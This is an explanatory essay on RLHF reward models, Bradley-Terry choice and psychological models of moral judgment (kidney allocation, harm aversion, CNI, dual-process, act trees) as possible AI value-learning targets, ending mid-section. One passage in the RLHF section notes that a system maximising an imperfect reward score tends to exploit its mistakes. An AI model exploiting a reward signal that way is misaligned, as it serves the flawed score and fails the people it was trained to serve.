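# Could computational models of human moral judgment serve as value-learning targets?

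## What would it mean to teach an AI a model of moral judgment?

Value learning means getting an AI system to infer what it should aim at from evidence about people, usually a large collection of human choices or ratings, instead of giving it a goal that a programmer wrote by hand. Cognitive scientists have separately built models of how people decide whether an act is right or wrong. Each model is a set of equations or a program that predicts people's verdict from a description of a situation, with a few adjustable numbers (parameters) that researchers fit to people's responses. Some researchers now propose combining the two approaches, so that an AI system would learn its aims partly from a model of how people reach moral judgments.

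In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, for example, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked 289 online workers to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each description stated the patient's age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (one drink a month or five a day) and other health (skin cancer in remission, or no other major problem). Every participant judged all 28 possible pairs of the eight possible patients, giving 8,092 answers in total. Participants chose the young, light-drinking, otherwise healthy patient in 94% of that patient's comparisons, and the patient with all three disadvantages in 6.4%. Other pairs were harder, such as a 70-year-old who hardly drank against a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had skin cancer in remission.

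One way for a machine to learn from these answers is to use a general-purpose learner, a statistical model such as a neural network that assumes little about how people judge. It takes in the described features of the two patients and adjusts many internal numbers until its outputs match what people chose. Those numbers need not correspond to anything a participant had in mind.

The alternative starts with a hypothesis about how the participant decides. For example, people might subtract separate amounts for old age, heavy drinking and cancer, then tend to choose the patient with the higher total. This model has three parameters, each of which is easy to interpret. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports twenty interviews about kidney decisions, in which people ignored some features, applied cut-offs to others and awarded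 points to each patient. A richer cognitive model can include steps like these, so that only the cut-offs and weights have to be estimated from data.

### From answers to a reward

Developers of large language models mostly take the general-purpose route, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe its usual stages. Developers first train the language model to imitate good responses that people have written. They then collect labelled preferences, data in which people mark which of two options is better, or whether an act is acceptable, without saying why. In one example from a public dataset, the question is who the president of South Africa is. One answer is just "Jacob Zuma"; the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The annotator preferred the longer answer.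 The reason could be its correctness, its caution or its fuller wording, and the label fits each explanation equally well.

From many such labels developers train a reward model, which scores the AI system's behaviour during training. It is often a language model whose last layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number. In the final stage they train the original system to produce responses that score highly. Written out, with $r$ for the reward model's score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the system $\pi$ should maximise

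$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \tau \, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting system $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\tau$ sets its strength. Without this penalty, a system that maximises an imperfect score tends to exploit the score's mistakes. The reward model is the learning target here, the quantity that training pushes the system to maximise. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, have no separate reward model but use an implicit difference in reward for the same purpose.

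A comparison such as "A is better than B" is not a number, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry rule:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Freedman and colleagues used an equivalent form of it. They gave the most favoured patient (A) a score of 1, and the fit then gave an identical patient with cancer in remission (B) a score of about 0.236. The natural logarithms of these scores are the rewards in the formula:

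- r(A) = 0 and r(B) = −1.44, so P = 1/(1 + e^−1.44) ≈ 0.81
- r(A) = 5 and r(B) = 3.56, so P = 1/(1 + e^−1.44) ≈ 0.81

The rule predicts that about 81 people in 100 would give A the kidney. Adding 5 to both rewards does not change this prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Training a reward model means searching for the rewards that make the observed labels most probable.

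A's score is more than four times B's because people rarely choose B over A. Freedman and colleagues point out that this does not make saving A four times as important. A near-unanimous preference on a trivial matter would also produce a wide gap. If an AI system treated the gap as a measure of moral weight, more labels of this kind could not correct the mistake.

### How much psychology to assume

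The Bradley-Terry rule is itself a simple model of how people choose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies it with the binary logit, a standard model of choice between two options. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists its assumptions: preferences are never circular, a single number captures the value of each option, only the difference between two options' numbers affects the choice, and it doesn't matter which annotator gave which answer. People often violate these assumptions.

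In an invented example from Freedman and colleagues, 63 of 100 people choose patient *a* over *b*, 58 choose *b* over *c*, and 72 choose *a* over *c*. Under the rule, the first two figures determine the third, because the odds multiply. Multiplying 63/37 by 58/42 gives about 2.35, so people should choose *a* over *c* about 70% of the time. The fitted model has to split the small discrepancy between 70% and 72% among the three pairs. If most people had preferred *c* to *a*, no set of scores could have reproduced their choices.

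Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, worked out which assumptions lead to which models. Suppose that the order of presentation makes no difference, and that the comparisons of *x* with *y* and of *y* with *z* together determine the comparison of *x* with *z*. Add a technical condition (every probability of choice occurs for some pair) and the person's choices must follow

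$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \sigma(h(x) - h(y))$$

where $h$ is some hidden score and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve. Bradley-Terry is the case in which $\sigma$ is the logistic curve. If the effects of different features also combine without interacting, $h$ breaks up into a sum with one term per feature. If each term is a straight line as well, and the curve is still the logistic one, the result is ordinary logistic regression, which is the three-penalty model of the kidney choice.

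A neural reward model assumes the logistic curve and leaves $h$ almost entirely open, while a cognitive model specifies some of the structure inside $h$. Both approaches therefore assume some psychological structure, but they differ in how much.

There is a good argument for assuming more about how human minds work. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that behaviour alone cannot rule out absurd explanations, such as that people systematically minimise what they want. Knowledge of human minds, especially of how people cope with limited time and attention, can rule these out. The paper also gives the main reason for caution, which is that any list of human heuristics and biases is only as good as current psychology, and a model that omits an important one will lead to wrong conclusions about what people value. Cushman, in *Computational Social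 Psychology*, writes that the precise numerical predictions of formal models of social thought are "rarely taken seriously" and that the models' real benefit is conceptual clarity. That benefit is only weak support for using such a model as the target an AI system optimises.

### What a cognitive model could do in training

Proposals to use cognitive models in value learning differ in where they put the model, and the risks differ accordingly.

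The model itself could be the target. Freedman and colleagues fed their scores into an algorithm for kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors trade donors. The algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the solution with the highest total score among those that reach this number. In simulations it matched the most favoured type of patient nearly twice as often as the least favoured type. When a psychological model is used this way, its errors feed directly into the decision. But when the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, the matches barely changed, so the size of the scores mattered little here.

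Cousins and colleagues use the cognitive model more loosely, as the family of functions from which fitting selects a target. An "editing" rule is first applied to each feature and can ignore it, flatten it or reduce it to yes or no. A fixed rule such as Bradley-Terry then combines the results. The kinds of steps allowed come from psychology, and fitting chooses among them based on a person's own answers.

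A cognitive model could also produce artificial training data. Developers could run it on many invented cases, train a neural network on the verdicts, and then correct the network with a smaller number of real human answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest something similar for formal systems of moral argument. The system would start from people's judgments and derive consistent sets of further judgments, and a language model would train on those. A network trained this way could later depart from the theory where human data contradict it, which is harder when the theory is the target.

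Finally, the model could guide the reasoning that a system learns to show. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) start from psychological evidence that people sometimes judge an act by applying a rule and sometimes by virtual bargaining, which means working out what the affected people would agree to if they could negotiate. They prompted language models to reason in one way or the other about cases such as whether to open an unreachable collaborator's protected file. They also propose training on written examples of such reasoning, which philosophers, mediators or a language model could supply. This approach uses the psychology to shape how the system reasons, so it doesn't need an equation to produce the score.

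### Judgments, preferences and conduct

All of this assumes that the labels record moral judgments, but they often record preferences or conduct instead. A moral judgment concerns what is permissible or what someone ought to do, a preference concerns what someone wants, and conduct is what the person does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give an example in which preference and moral judgment differ. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that generates copyrighted stories, but judge that it should not do so once they consider the law and the interests of copyright holders. Training an AI system on the first answer would teach it users' preferences rather than their moral judgments.

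The word "preference" hides the difference, because it can refer to a disposition to choose, a liking, or an overall judgment that one option is better. In RLHF, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe, annotators are mostly not reporting what they want at all. They are judging whether a response meets a standard such as helpfulness or harmlessness. The kidney survey is also closer to judgment than to preference, since it asked which patient should receive the organ. Even so, it does not reveal whether participants thought the opposite choice would have been wrong or merely second best. For a verdict on a single act, a modeller can compare the act's score with a cut-off $c$ instead of with a rival's score:

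$$P(\text{acceptable}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - c)}}$$

People's conduct also differs from their moral judgments. *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas* reports an experiment in which 240 people considered 24 dilemmas, answering either "Is it acceptable to…" or "Would you do…". A close relationship with the potential victim influenced what people said they would do more than what they called acceptable. Both questions were hypothetical, and FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, found that hypothetical choices could sharply contradict real ones. Giving participants more detail about the situation brought their answers closer to their behaviour. So a system that infers values by watching people may well end up with a different target from one that infers them from questionnaires. Computational work on moral judgments is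 also sparser than work on moral decision-making, according to *Computational Approaches to Morality* (2023).

### Three tests

Three tests help show whether a cognitive model is a better target than labels alone. Passing all three would not settle whether people's judgments are the right target.

The first is accuracy, meaning how well the model predicts answers it was not fitted on. A raw percentage means little without the noise ceiling, which is the best score any model could reach given that answers vary from person to person and from day to day. If 81 people in 100 choose patient A, a model that makes one prediction for everybody cannot be right more than 81% of the time on that pair. Even with a separate model for each person, accuracy is limited because a person's own answers can vary. If someone gives their usual answer to a question with probability 0.9, independently each time,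 their answers on two occasions will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and no model can predict them better than 90% of the time. People often waver in this way in the kidney case. Of the twenty people Keswani and colleagues interviewed, four changed their opinions during the conversation and six expressed uncertainty about their judgments.

The second test is performance on unfamiliar cases. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was fitted on and the cases it must handle later. The kidney survey, for example, included only patients aged 30 or 70. A model with a single penalty for age can handle a 50-year-old only by assuming how the penalty grows with age. A neural network will also output a number for that patient, but nothing in the survey data constrains that number. Training can also cause distribution shift, because a system optimising a reward model moves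 towards responses unlike the ones annotators compared.

The third test is process fidelity, the degree to which the model reaches its answers by the same steps people use. A participant might prefer a patient with two dependents to an otherwise identical patient with none. One model could predict this by counting dependents, and another by checking only whether a patient has any, as some of the people in Keswani's interviews did. Both would be correct, so a survey containing only such pairs would not show which one matches the participant's reasoning. If one patient had one dependent and the other had four, the counting model would favour the patient with four, while the other model would rate them equally.

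## How do models weigh harm against benefit?

Many models of moral judgment, like the three-penalty model of the kidney choice, turn a weighted sum of considerations into a probability that someone will choose or approve an act. Researchers have fitted such models to answers from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare. In such a model, enough benefit can outweigh any harm, and psychologists disagree about whether people think that way.

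### Money against electric shocks

*Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making* (Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2014) measured harm aversion, a distaste for harming others, in terms of money. One participant, the Decider, chose repeatedly between less money with fewer painful electric shocks and more money with more shocks. The Decider always received the money, but the shocks went to the Decider in some trials and to an anonymous stranger in others. The researchers separately varied whether the Decider paid to reduce the pain or profited by increasing it.

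Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, give the model that best described these choices. The value of picking the more harmful option is

$$V = (1-\kappa)\,\Delta m - \kappa\,\Delta s$$

where $\Delta m$ is the extra money, $\Delta s$ is the number of extra shocks and $\kappa$ is the person's harm aversion. The probability of picking that option is

$$P(\text{harmful option}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta V}}$$

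and $\beta$ measures how consistently the person follows their own values. The model has one $\kappa$ for shocks to oneself and another for shocks to the stranger.

Suppose the harmful option brings £6 more and five more shocks. Take an invented person with $\beta = 1$, whose $\kappa$ is 0.5 for their own pain and 0.6 for a stranger's:

- Shocks to self: V = 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5, so P ≈ 0.62
- Shocks to the stranger: V = 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 5 = −0.6, so P ≈ 0.35

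The options are equally attractive when each extra shock pays $\kappa/(1-\kappa)$ pounds. This person wants £1 for each shock they suffer and £1.50 for each shock the stranger suffers. The price does not depend on $\beta$, which is an advantage over the kidney scores. Because money provides a common unit, the fit can separate a person's exchange rate from their consistency.

Most participants gave up more money to reduce the stranger's pain than their own, a pattern called hyperaltruism. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* reports the same pattern in an online version with imaginary shocks, where people chose the less harmful option in 46% of trials when a stranger would be shocked and 37% when they would be shocked themselves.

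A higher $\kappa$ for strangers has two possible explanations. People might find a stranger's pain worse than their own, or they might value money less when it comes from hurting someone else. Raising $\kappa$ increases the weight on pain and lowers the weight on money, so choices alone cannot distinguish these explanations. Yu and colleagues describe a brain-imaging study that supports the second. The more hyperaltruistic participants were, the less their striatum, a region involved in valuing rewards, responded to profits from the stranger's pain relative to profits from their own pain. No brain region showed a matching pattern in its response to the pain itself. A model can therefore predict these choices well even if we don't know which explanation is correct.

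In a variant of the task that measures judgment rather than conduct, participants rated how blameworthy someone else's choices were. According to Yu and colleagues, blame rose with the number of extra shocks and fell as the extra money increased, so participants treated a large profit as a partial excuse. Participants' own values of $\kappa$ also affected how much pain and profit counted in their ratings. Conduct and judgment thus seem to involve similar trade-offs, at least in this task.

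An AI system should not treat a person's $\kappa$ as a fixed fact about their values. *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* (2025) reports that hyperaltruism nearly disappeared when participants weighed shocks against losing money instead of gaining it. *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making* (Volz, Welborn and colleagues, 2017) replicated hyperaltruism but also found a selfish bias when people could accept harm to themselves to benefit someone else. Weights fitted in one of these settings would give wrong predictions in another.

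### Weights that depend on relationships

The shock task involves only one kind of stranger. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, ask how a child who watches a few people make decisions could learn how to weigh the welfare of people the child has never met. Their model starts with a selfish agent $i$, whose utility $U^0_i$ is simply the agent's own welfare. A moral agent's utility also includes other people's:

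$$U^1_i = (1-\gamma_i)\,U^0_i + \gamma_i \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_{ij}\,U^0_j$$

Here $\gamma_i$ is the overall weight on others and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight on person $j$. The researchers call these utilities recursive because one person's utility contains other people's. The weight on each person comes from their relationship to the agent:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \phi_{ij} + \sum_p w_i^p f^p(i,j)$$

The function $f^p$ equals 1 if relationship $p$ holds between the two people and 0 otherwise, and $w_i^p$ is how much that relationship matters to the agent. Besides the self, the relationships are kin, shared group, common humanity, direct reciprocity (the two help each other) and indirect reciprocity (both belong to a wider circle of cooperators). The extra term $\phi_{ij}$ covers personal feelings that none of these explains.

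For example, suppose someone puts a weight of 0.4 on self, 0.3 on kin, 0.2 on group and 0.1 on all people. Their brother, who belongs to the same group, gets 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6, and an outsider gets 0.1. If they can give the brother 5 units of welfare or the outsider 20, they will tend to help the brother, because his weighted gain is 0.6 × 5 = 3 and the outsider's is 0.1 × 20 = 2. If the outsider would gain 40 units, the outsider's weighted gain is 4, so they will tend to help the outsider. The same weights apply to anyone whose relationships are known, including people they have never met.

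A learner has to infer people's weights from their choices. Under Bayes' rule, a set of weights becomes more credible the better it explains the choices the learner has seen. The inference is hierarchical because the learner also assumes that individuals' weights vary around a group average, and estimates that average at the same time. The learner can therefore learn something about the other members of a group by watching one of them.

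Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this on a simulated society of 20 agents in two groups. The learner saw 500, 1,000 or 2,000 decisions, mostly by relatives and members of its own group. It quickly recovered their weights but remained uncertain about the other group's. It identified the circle of cooperators sooner than individual pairs who helped each other. Even the smallest sample averages 25 decisions per agent, so learning from this "sparse" data still requires a fair amount of observation.

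In further simulations, the learner adjusts its own weights. One rule moves them towards the weights of the people it values, starting with a caregiver. Another adjusts them to fit the learner's feelings about particular people. When a learner in a narrow-minded society became attached to an outsider who was not a cooperator, it could make its weights consistent only by caring much more about everybody. Hatred of one individual narrowed the learner's concern. An AI system built on these rules would therefore depend heavily on whom it was first set to value.

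The researchers chose the relationships, set the strengths of the attachments by hand and described the exact mathematical form as provisional. They did not fit any of this to human judgments. The simulated agents chose using the same equations that the learner assumed, so the simulations show that a learner could recover the weights if people decided this way, but they do not test whether people do. The simulations also start from a number for each person's welfare, which an AI system would first have to work out from a description of the situation.

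### Separating consequences, norms and inaction

In both of these models, people refuse to cause harm because they give it heavy weight, but real people can refuse for other reasons. In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a bridge into its path. Researchers usually call pushing him utilitarian, because it saves more lives, and refusing deontological, because it follows a rule against killing. A person who refuses may be following the rule, may care little about the five, or may dislike intervening in general.

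Gawronski and Ng (2024) note in *Beyond Trolleyology* that people with strong psychopathic traits are more likely to favour pushing. This could be because they care more about saving lives, but it is much more plausible that killing troubles them less. A yes-or-no answer is consistent with both explanations.

The CNI model (consequences, norms and inaction) separates these influences by using four versions of each dilemma. In one set, a hospital director must decide what to do about a foreign student with a contagious virus. In two versions, the director could give the student a drug that would stop the virus spreading but would kill the student, so a norm forbids acting. In the other two, the student will die unless the director sends them home for treatment, which risks spreading the virus, so a norm requires acting. In one version of each pair, the virus is deadly to children and the elderly,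 and in the other it causes only stomach cramps, which changes whether acting does more good than harm.

The model describes each answer as a path through a tree. With probability $C$, the answer follows the consequences. If it doesn't, it follows the norm with probability $N$. If it follows neither, the person does nothing with probability $I$ and acts with probability $1-I$. The table applies the resulting equations to two invented people, Ana ($C = 0.2$, $N = 0.5$, $I = 0.6$) and Ben ($C = 0.2$, $N = 0$, $I = 0.8$).

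| Version | Probability of acting | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids acting, benefits exceed costs | $C + (1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$ | 36% | 36% |
| Norm forbids acting, costs exceed benefits | $(1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$ | 16% | 16% |
| Norm requires acting, benefits exceed costs | $C + (1-C)N + (1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$ | 76% | 36% |
| Norm requires acting, costs exceed benefits | $(1-C)N + (1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$ | 56% | 16% |

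Conventional dilemmas such as the footbridge case correspond to the top row, where Ana and Ben look identical. The bottom two rows show that Ana cares about the norm and Ben just tends not to act. Changing the consequences shifts both people's answers by 20 percentage points, which gives $C$. Changing the norm shifts Ana's by 40 points and Ben's by none, which gives $N$. Because the model fits four rates with three parameters, it also makes the testable prediction that consequences have the same effect under both kinds of norm.

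Gawronski and Ng report that the model has fitted the data adequately in all but a few studies. When the same people took the test a month apart, their scores correlated at 0.81 for consequences and 0.84 for norms, but only at 0.41 for inaction.

The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin objected in 2020 that the four versions do not isolate norms cleanly. In the student's case, for example, switching the norm replaces giving a fatal drug with arranging a journey, so the act changes along with the rule. They also argued that reluctance to act could explain most refusals in ordinary dilemmas. Gawronski and his co-workers replied that this criticism misread parts of the model and that their main findings held up under reanalysis. Their reply supports using the scores to measure differences between people more than it supports the claim that $N$ measures only respect for norms.

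The CNI model would be of limited use as a learning target. It has no input for how many people are at risk or how badly they would suffer. Someone has to decide in advance what the norm requires and whether the benefits outweigh the harms, and those are often the difficult parts of a moral problem.

### Two processes, or three votes

The CNI model measures what influences an answer but not how the mind produces it. The dual-process account, developed mainly by the psychologist Joshua Greene, tries to explain that mechanism. *On the Wrong Track* (Kahane, 2012) divides the account into two claims, that automatic processing generates deontological judgments and that controlled processing generates utilitarian ones. Evidence for one does not automatically support the other. In the footbridge case, an emotional alarm at the thought of pushing someone competes with a calculation that five deaths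 are worse than one. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025), a critique of the account, still calls it perhaps the most influential theory to come out of research on such dilemmas. Greene has been willing to drop the idea that the emotional response is reliably faster, but still holds that the two responses come from different processes.

*Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013) restates the conflict in terms of reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward and punishment. A model-based system predicts the outcomes of each action and values those outcomes. A model-free system values the actions themselves, based on past experience. Hitting and pushing people have usually led to punishment or cries of distress, so this system gives pushing a negative value even when it would save lives. A third system, the Pavlovian, reacts by reflex and tends to suppress action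 when it predicts something unpleasant.

Each system assigns values to the possible actions. An S-shaped curve turns the sum of an action's values into a probability, as in the shock model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model-based system gives a value of +4 to killing one person to save five. If the act is pushing, the other systems might contribute −3 and −2, for a total of −1 and a 27% chance of approval. If it is flipping a switch that opens a trapdoor under the man, they might contribute −1 and −1.5, for a total of +1.5 and an 82% chance. This would explain why people object more to pushing although the outcomes are identical. Crockett also suggests that Pavlovian reactions can cut short the search through consequences, which might explain why people distinguish between harm as a means and harm as a side effect.

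Several findings fit this account. Crockett notes that patients with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, which seems to combine model-based and model-free values, give fewer deontological answers in cases like pushing. Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, found that people relied more on model-free learning when the harm would fall on others than on themselves. But that study used a learning task, and Crockett did not estimate the three votes from people's answers to dilemmas. The account explains known patterns better than it predicts answers to new cases.

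### When people can compromise

In an earlier version of the dual-process theory, the emotional alarm could not be traded off the way votes can. Fiery Cushman and Greene suggested in 2012 that the alarm acts as an absolute demand that no amount of benefit can outweigh. The usual dilemmas cannot test this because they offer no middle option.

Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, devised a wartime dilemma that allows compromises between sparing civilians and saving soldiers. Country A is certain to win a war against country B and can end it sooner by bombing civilians. In one version, 6 million soldiers will die if there is no bombing, and killing 4 million civilians would save nearly all of them. Intermediate options save about six soldiers for every four civilians killed. The study asked 1,745 American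 adults what they felt was morally right in 21 scenarios with different numbers, 15 of which offered intermediate options. Each person went through the scenarios twice, and what changed the second time was either whether the civilians had supported the war or whether the soldiers had volunteered.

Seventy-one percent of participants chose a compromise in at least one of the two rounds. These participants picked a middle option 58% of the time when one was available, far too often to be accidental. This is strong evidence that people don't treat the ban on killing civilians as absolute, at least in a hypothetical war.

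The researchers then checked whether each person's answers were consistent, using a test from economics called the generalized axiom of revealed preferences (GARP). Suppose someone saves 6 million soldiers and no civilians when they could have saved 3 million soldiers and 2 million civilians. In another scenario they save 2 million civilians and no soldiers when they could have saved 7 million soldiers. If saving more lives of either kind is always better, no single ranking can produce both choices. Across 21 scenarios a person could commit up to 152 such violations. These are the results for the baseline description, in which neither civilians nor soldiers were willing participants:

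| Group | No violations | Median violations |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 0 |
| Participants who compromised | 59% | 0 |
| Simulated: random answers | about 0% | 61 |
| Simulated: respond to the numbers as people do on average, otherwise random | about 0% | 45 |
| Simulated: consistent except for one random slip | 39% | 1 |
| Simulated: consistent extreme answers, with compromises added as mistakes | 39% | 3 |

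Guzmán and colleagues conclude that people have a moral trade-off system, which builds a "rightness function" for the situation and picks the available option that scores highest. Greene replied in a letter that dual-process theory "does not deny that people can make compromise judgments". In *Reply to Greene* (Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues, 2023), the team answered that this missed their main point, which was that the compromises were consistent with one another. They wrote that Greene's letter relied on a later version of the theory, in which the mind combines emotional aversion with a utilitarian assessment. That version does not specify how many civilians should die, and it has no mechanism to keep a series of compromises consistent.

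The consistency result is hard to reconcile with a random contest between emotion and reason. It does not rule out two processes, because a mind that added the outputs of two systems by a fixed rule and chose the option with the highest total could pass the same test. Cosmides and colleagues correctly note that the existing theory does not specify such a rule.

The claim that the judgments must be intuitive is also weaker than it looks. Guzmán and colleagues argue that nobody could consciously keep track of up to 435 preference relations. But a simple conscious rule such as "always go halfway" would need no tracking, and the resulting choices would be perfectly consistent if every point between the extremes were available. On average, participants saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them, so they cannot all have followed that rule, though some might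 have.

For value learning, the most useful result is the function itself. With $c$ for civilians spared and $s$ for soldiers saved, the average answers fitted

$$v(c,s) = \alpha^{1/\sigma} c^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + (1-\alpha)^{1/\sigma} s^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on civilians and $\sigma$ is how sharply the answer responds to the number of soldiers saved per civilian. The estimate of $\sigma$ was about 2 throughout. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.61 in the baseline, 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. In the version with 6 million soldiers at risk, maximising this function in the baseline means sparing about 2.0 million civilians and saving about 2.9 million soldiers. If the soldiers are volunteers, it means sparing about 2.9 million civilians and saving only about 1.6 million soldiers.

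The function gives an AI system a graded target and can extend to new numbers within the same kind of war, but it does not determine what $\alpha$ should be when the story changes. The researchers propose that the mind sets new weights for each situation, and they leave open how it combines the conflicting values. They also fitted the equation to the average participant, and if participants hold opposite extreme views, their average can be a compromise that few of them would endorse.

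### Judgments as accumulating evidence

These models predict which option people choose but not how long they take to choose. Drift-diffusion models predict both by assuming that a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation* (Zhu, Grueschow and colleagues, 2026) used a drift-diffusion model to compare moral choices with simple visual ones. First, 53 students rated 73 pictures for the severity of the moral violation shown and for how much of a frame each picture covered. They then made 320 choices between pairs of pictures in a brain scanner, alternating between moral blocks, where they picked the worse violation, and visual blocks, where they picked the larger picture.

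Four versions of the model competed, and the same one won for both kinds of choice. In it, evidence builds up at an average rate $kE$, where $E$ is the difference between the two pictures and $k$ is the person's efficiency. The threshold $a$ stays constant during the choice. If the noise has a standard size and the process starts midway between the thresholds, the probability of a correct choice is

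$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-akE}}$$

This is the same logistic curve as in the Bradley-Terry rule, but here it follows from how evidence accumulates. With an invented value of $ak = 8$, 58% of choices are correct when the difference is 4 points on the 100-point severity scale ($E = 0.04$), and 90% are correct when it is 28 points. Smaller differences also lead to slower answers. Response times could therefore help a reward model distinguish a weak preference from a strong one, which a single label cannot do.

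People who were efficient at moral choices also tended to be efficient at visual ones (a correlation of 0.45), and the same was true of caution (0.54). But no brain region responded significantly to the difficulty of both kinds of choice. One part of the right temporoparietal junction became more active as moral choices got harder, while a nearby part became less active as visual choices got harder. The same equation can therefore describe two kinds of decision that the brain carries out differently.

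In this experiment, a moral choice counted as "correct" if it matched the participant's own earlier ratings. The model explains how people compare two acts once they have a sense of how bad each one is, but not why they rate a picture of a robbery higher than a picture of someone drinking.

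## How do models handle intention and cause?

In the switch case, a bystander can turn a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. In the footbridge dilemma, saving the five means pushing a man off a footbridge. Cushman (2013) notes in *Action, Outcome, and Value* that a large majority of people would sacrifice the one person in the switch case, but only a small minority would in the footbridge dilemma.

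Any model whose only inputs are the numbers killed and saved must give both cases the same score, because one person is killed and five are saved in each. Suppose 85% of people approve of turning the trolley and 15% approve of pushing (invented figures). The best single prediction is 50%, which is 35 points off in each case. More data or a larger neural network would not help, because the input does not include what distinguishes the two cases. The function fitted to the wartime bombing choices could match both answers only if someone chose a different weight on the victim for each case.

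### Turning a story into a tree

The legal scholar John Mikhail thinks people judge acts by unconscious rules, much as speakers follow the grammar of their language without being able to state it. In early experiments by Mikhail and co-workers, participants largely agreed in their verdicts but justified them with widely varying principles.

According to this theory of moral grammar, people first turn a story into an "act tree" and then apply rules to the tree. Building the tree takes four steps:

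1. Put the events in order and work out which caused which.
2. Mark the good effects, such as preventing a death, and the bad ones.
3. Decide what the agent was aiming at.
4. Treat everything on the path from the act to the aim as a means, and everything that branches off the path as a side effect.

Stories often leave out the agent's aim. Someone who raises a hand and hits a person getting up from a chair may have wanted to hit them, or may just have been eager to answer a question. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) discuss how people settle such cases, and Mikhail's proposal is that they start by assuming the agent meant the good effects. With that assumption, the two trolley trees look like this:

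- Switch: throw the switch → trolley turns → five survive. Side branch: trolley turns → trolley hits the man → the man dies.
- Footbridge: push the man → trolley hits the man → trolley stops → five survive. Side branch: trolley hits the man → the man dies.

The man's death is on a side branch in both trees, so a rule against killing as a means would not distinguish the two cases. Mikhail's rule concerns contact because the collision is a means only on the footbridge. *Any Animal Whatever* (Mikhail, 2013) takes the rule from the law of battery, which requires a voluntary act, an intention to bring about harmful or offensive contact, and harmful contact that results. Pushing the man meets all three conditions, though consent or a legal privilege can still excuse an act that meets them.

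A second rule covers harm that the agent foresees but does not intend. It resembles the doctrine of double effect, which permits an act if the agent intends only its good effects and these outweigh the bad ones. The rule permits turning the trolley because five lives outweigh one and the collision is a side effect.

Mikhail also uses this analysis against the dual-process account, which holds that an emotional alarm response makes people object to pushing. Joshua Greene and co-workers based that account partly on brain scans of people considering 25 "personal" dilemmas. Mikhail classifies 22 of them as battery or homicide and two more as rape or sexual battery. Only five of the 19 "impersonal" dilemmas involve battery, and the battery is intentional in only one of those. The scans may therefore show the brain recognising violent wrongs and then reacting with emotion. Because nearly all the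 "personal" dilemmas were also violent wrongs, the scans can't show whether the recognition or the emotion comes first.

There is some evidence that people represent actions as act trees. In *The Mental Representation of Human Action*, Levine, Leslie and Mikhail (2018) develop a method for testing which act tree people have in mind, and argue that it captures their representation of actions better than an alternative approach does.

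### Inferring what the agent intended

Moral grammar sorts acts into permitted and forbidden, but approval comes in degrees. *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) presents a model that predicts what share of people will find an act permissible.

The model starts with an influence diagram, a chart whose arrows run from causes to effects. One box contains the decision, here whether to throw the switch. Other boxes show which track the trolley takes, whom it hits and who dies. The last boxes show how much the agent values each result. The agent picks the option with the highest expected value. The model deducts a small amount from the value of acting, so an agent with nothing to gain does nothing.

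To find out what the agent intended, the model deletes part of the diagram and works out the best choice again. If the choice changes, the deleted part was a reason for acting and the agent intended it. The model looks for the smallest deletions that have this effect. In the switch case, let saving the five be worth 5, the man's death −1 and the effort −0.1 (an invented cost), with doing nothing worth 0:

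- Full diagram: 5 − 1 − 0.1 = 3.9, so the agent throws the switch.
- Without the boxes for the man: 5 − 0.1 = 4.9. The agent still throws it, so hitting and killing him were side effects.
- Without the boxes for the five: −1 − 0.1 = −1.1. The agent leaves the switch alone, so saving the five was intentional.

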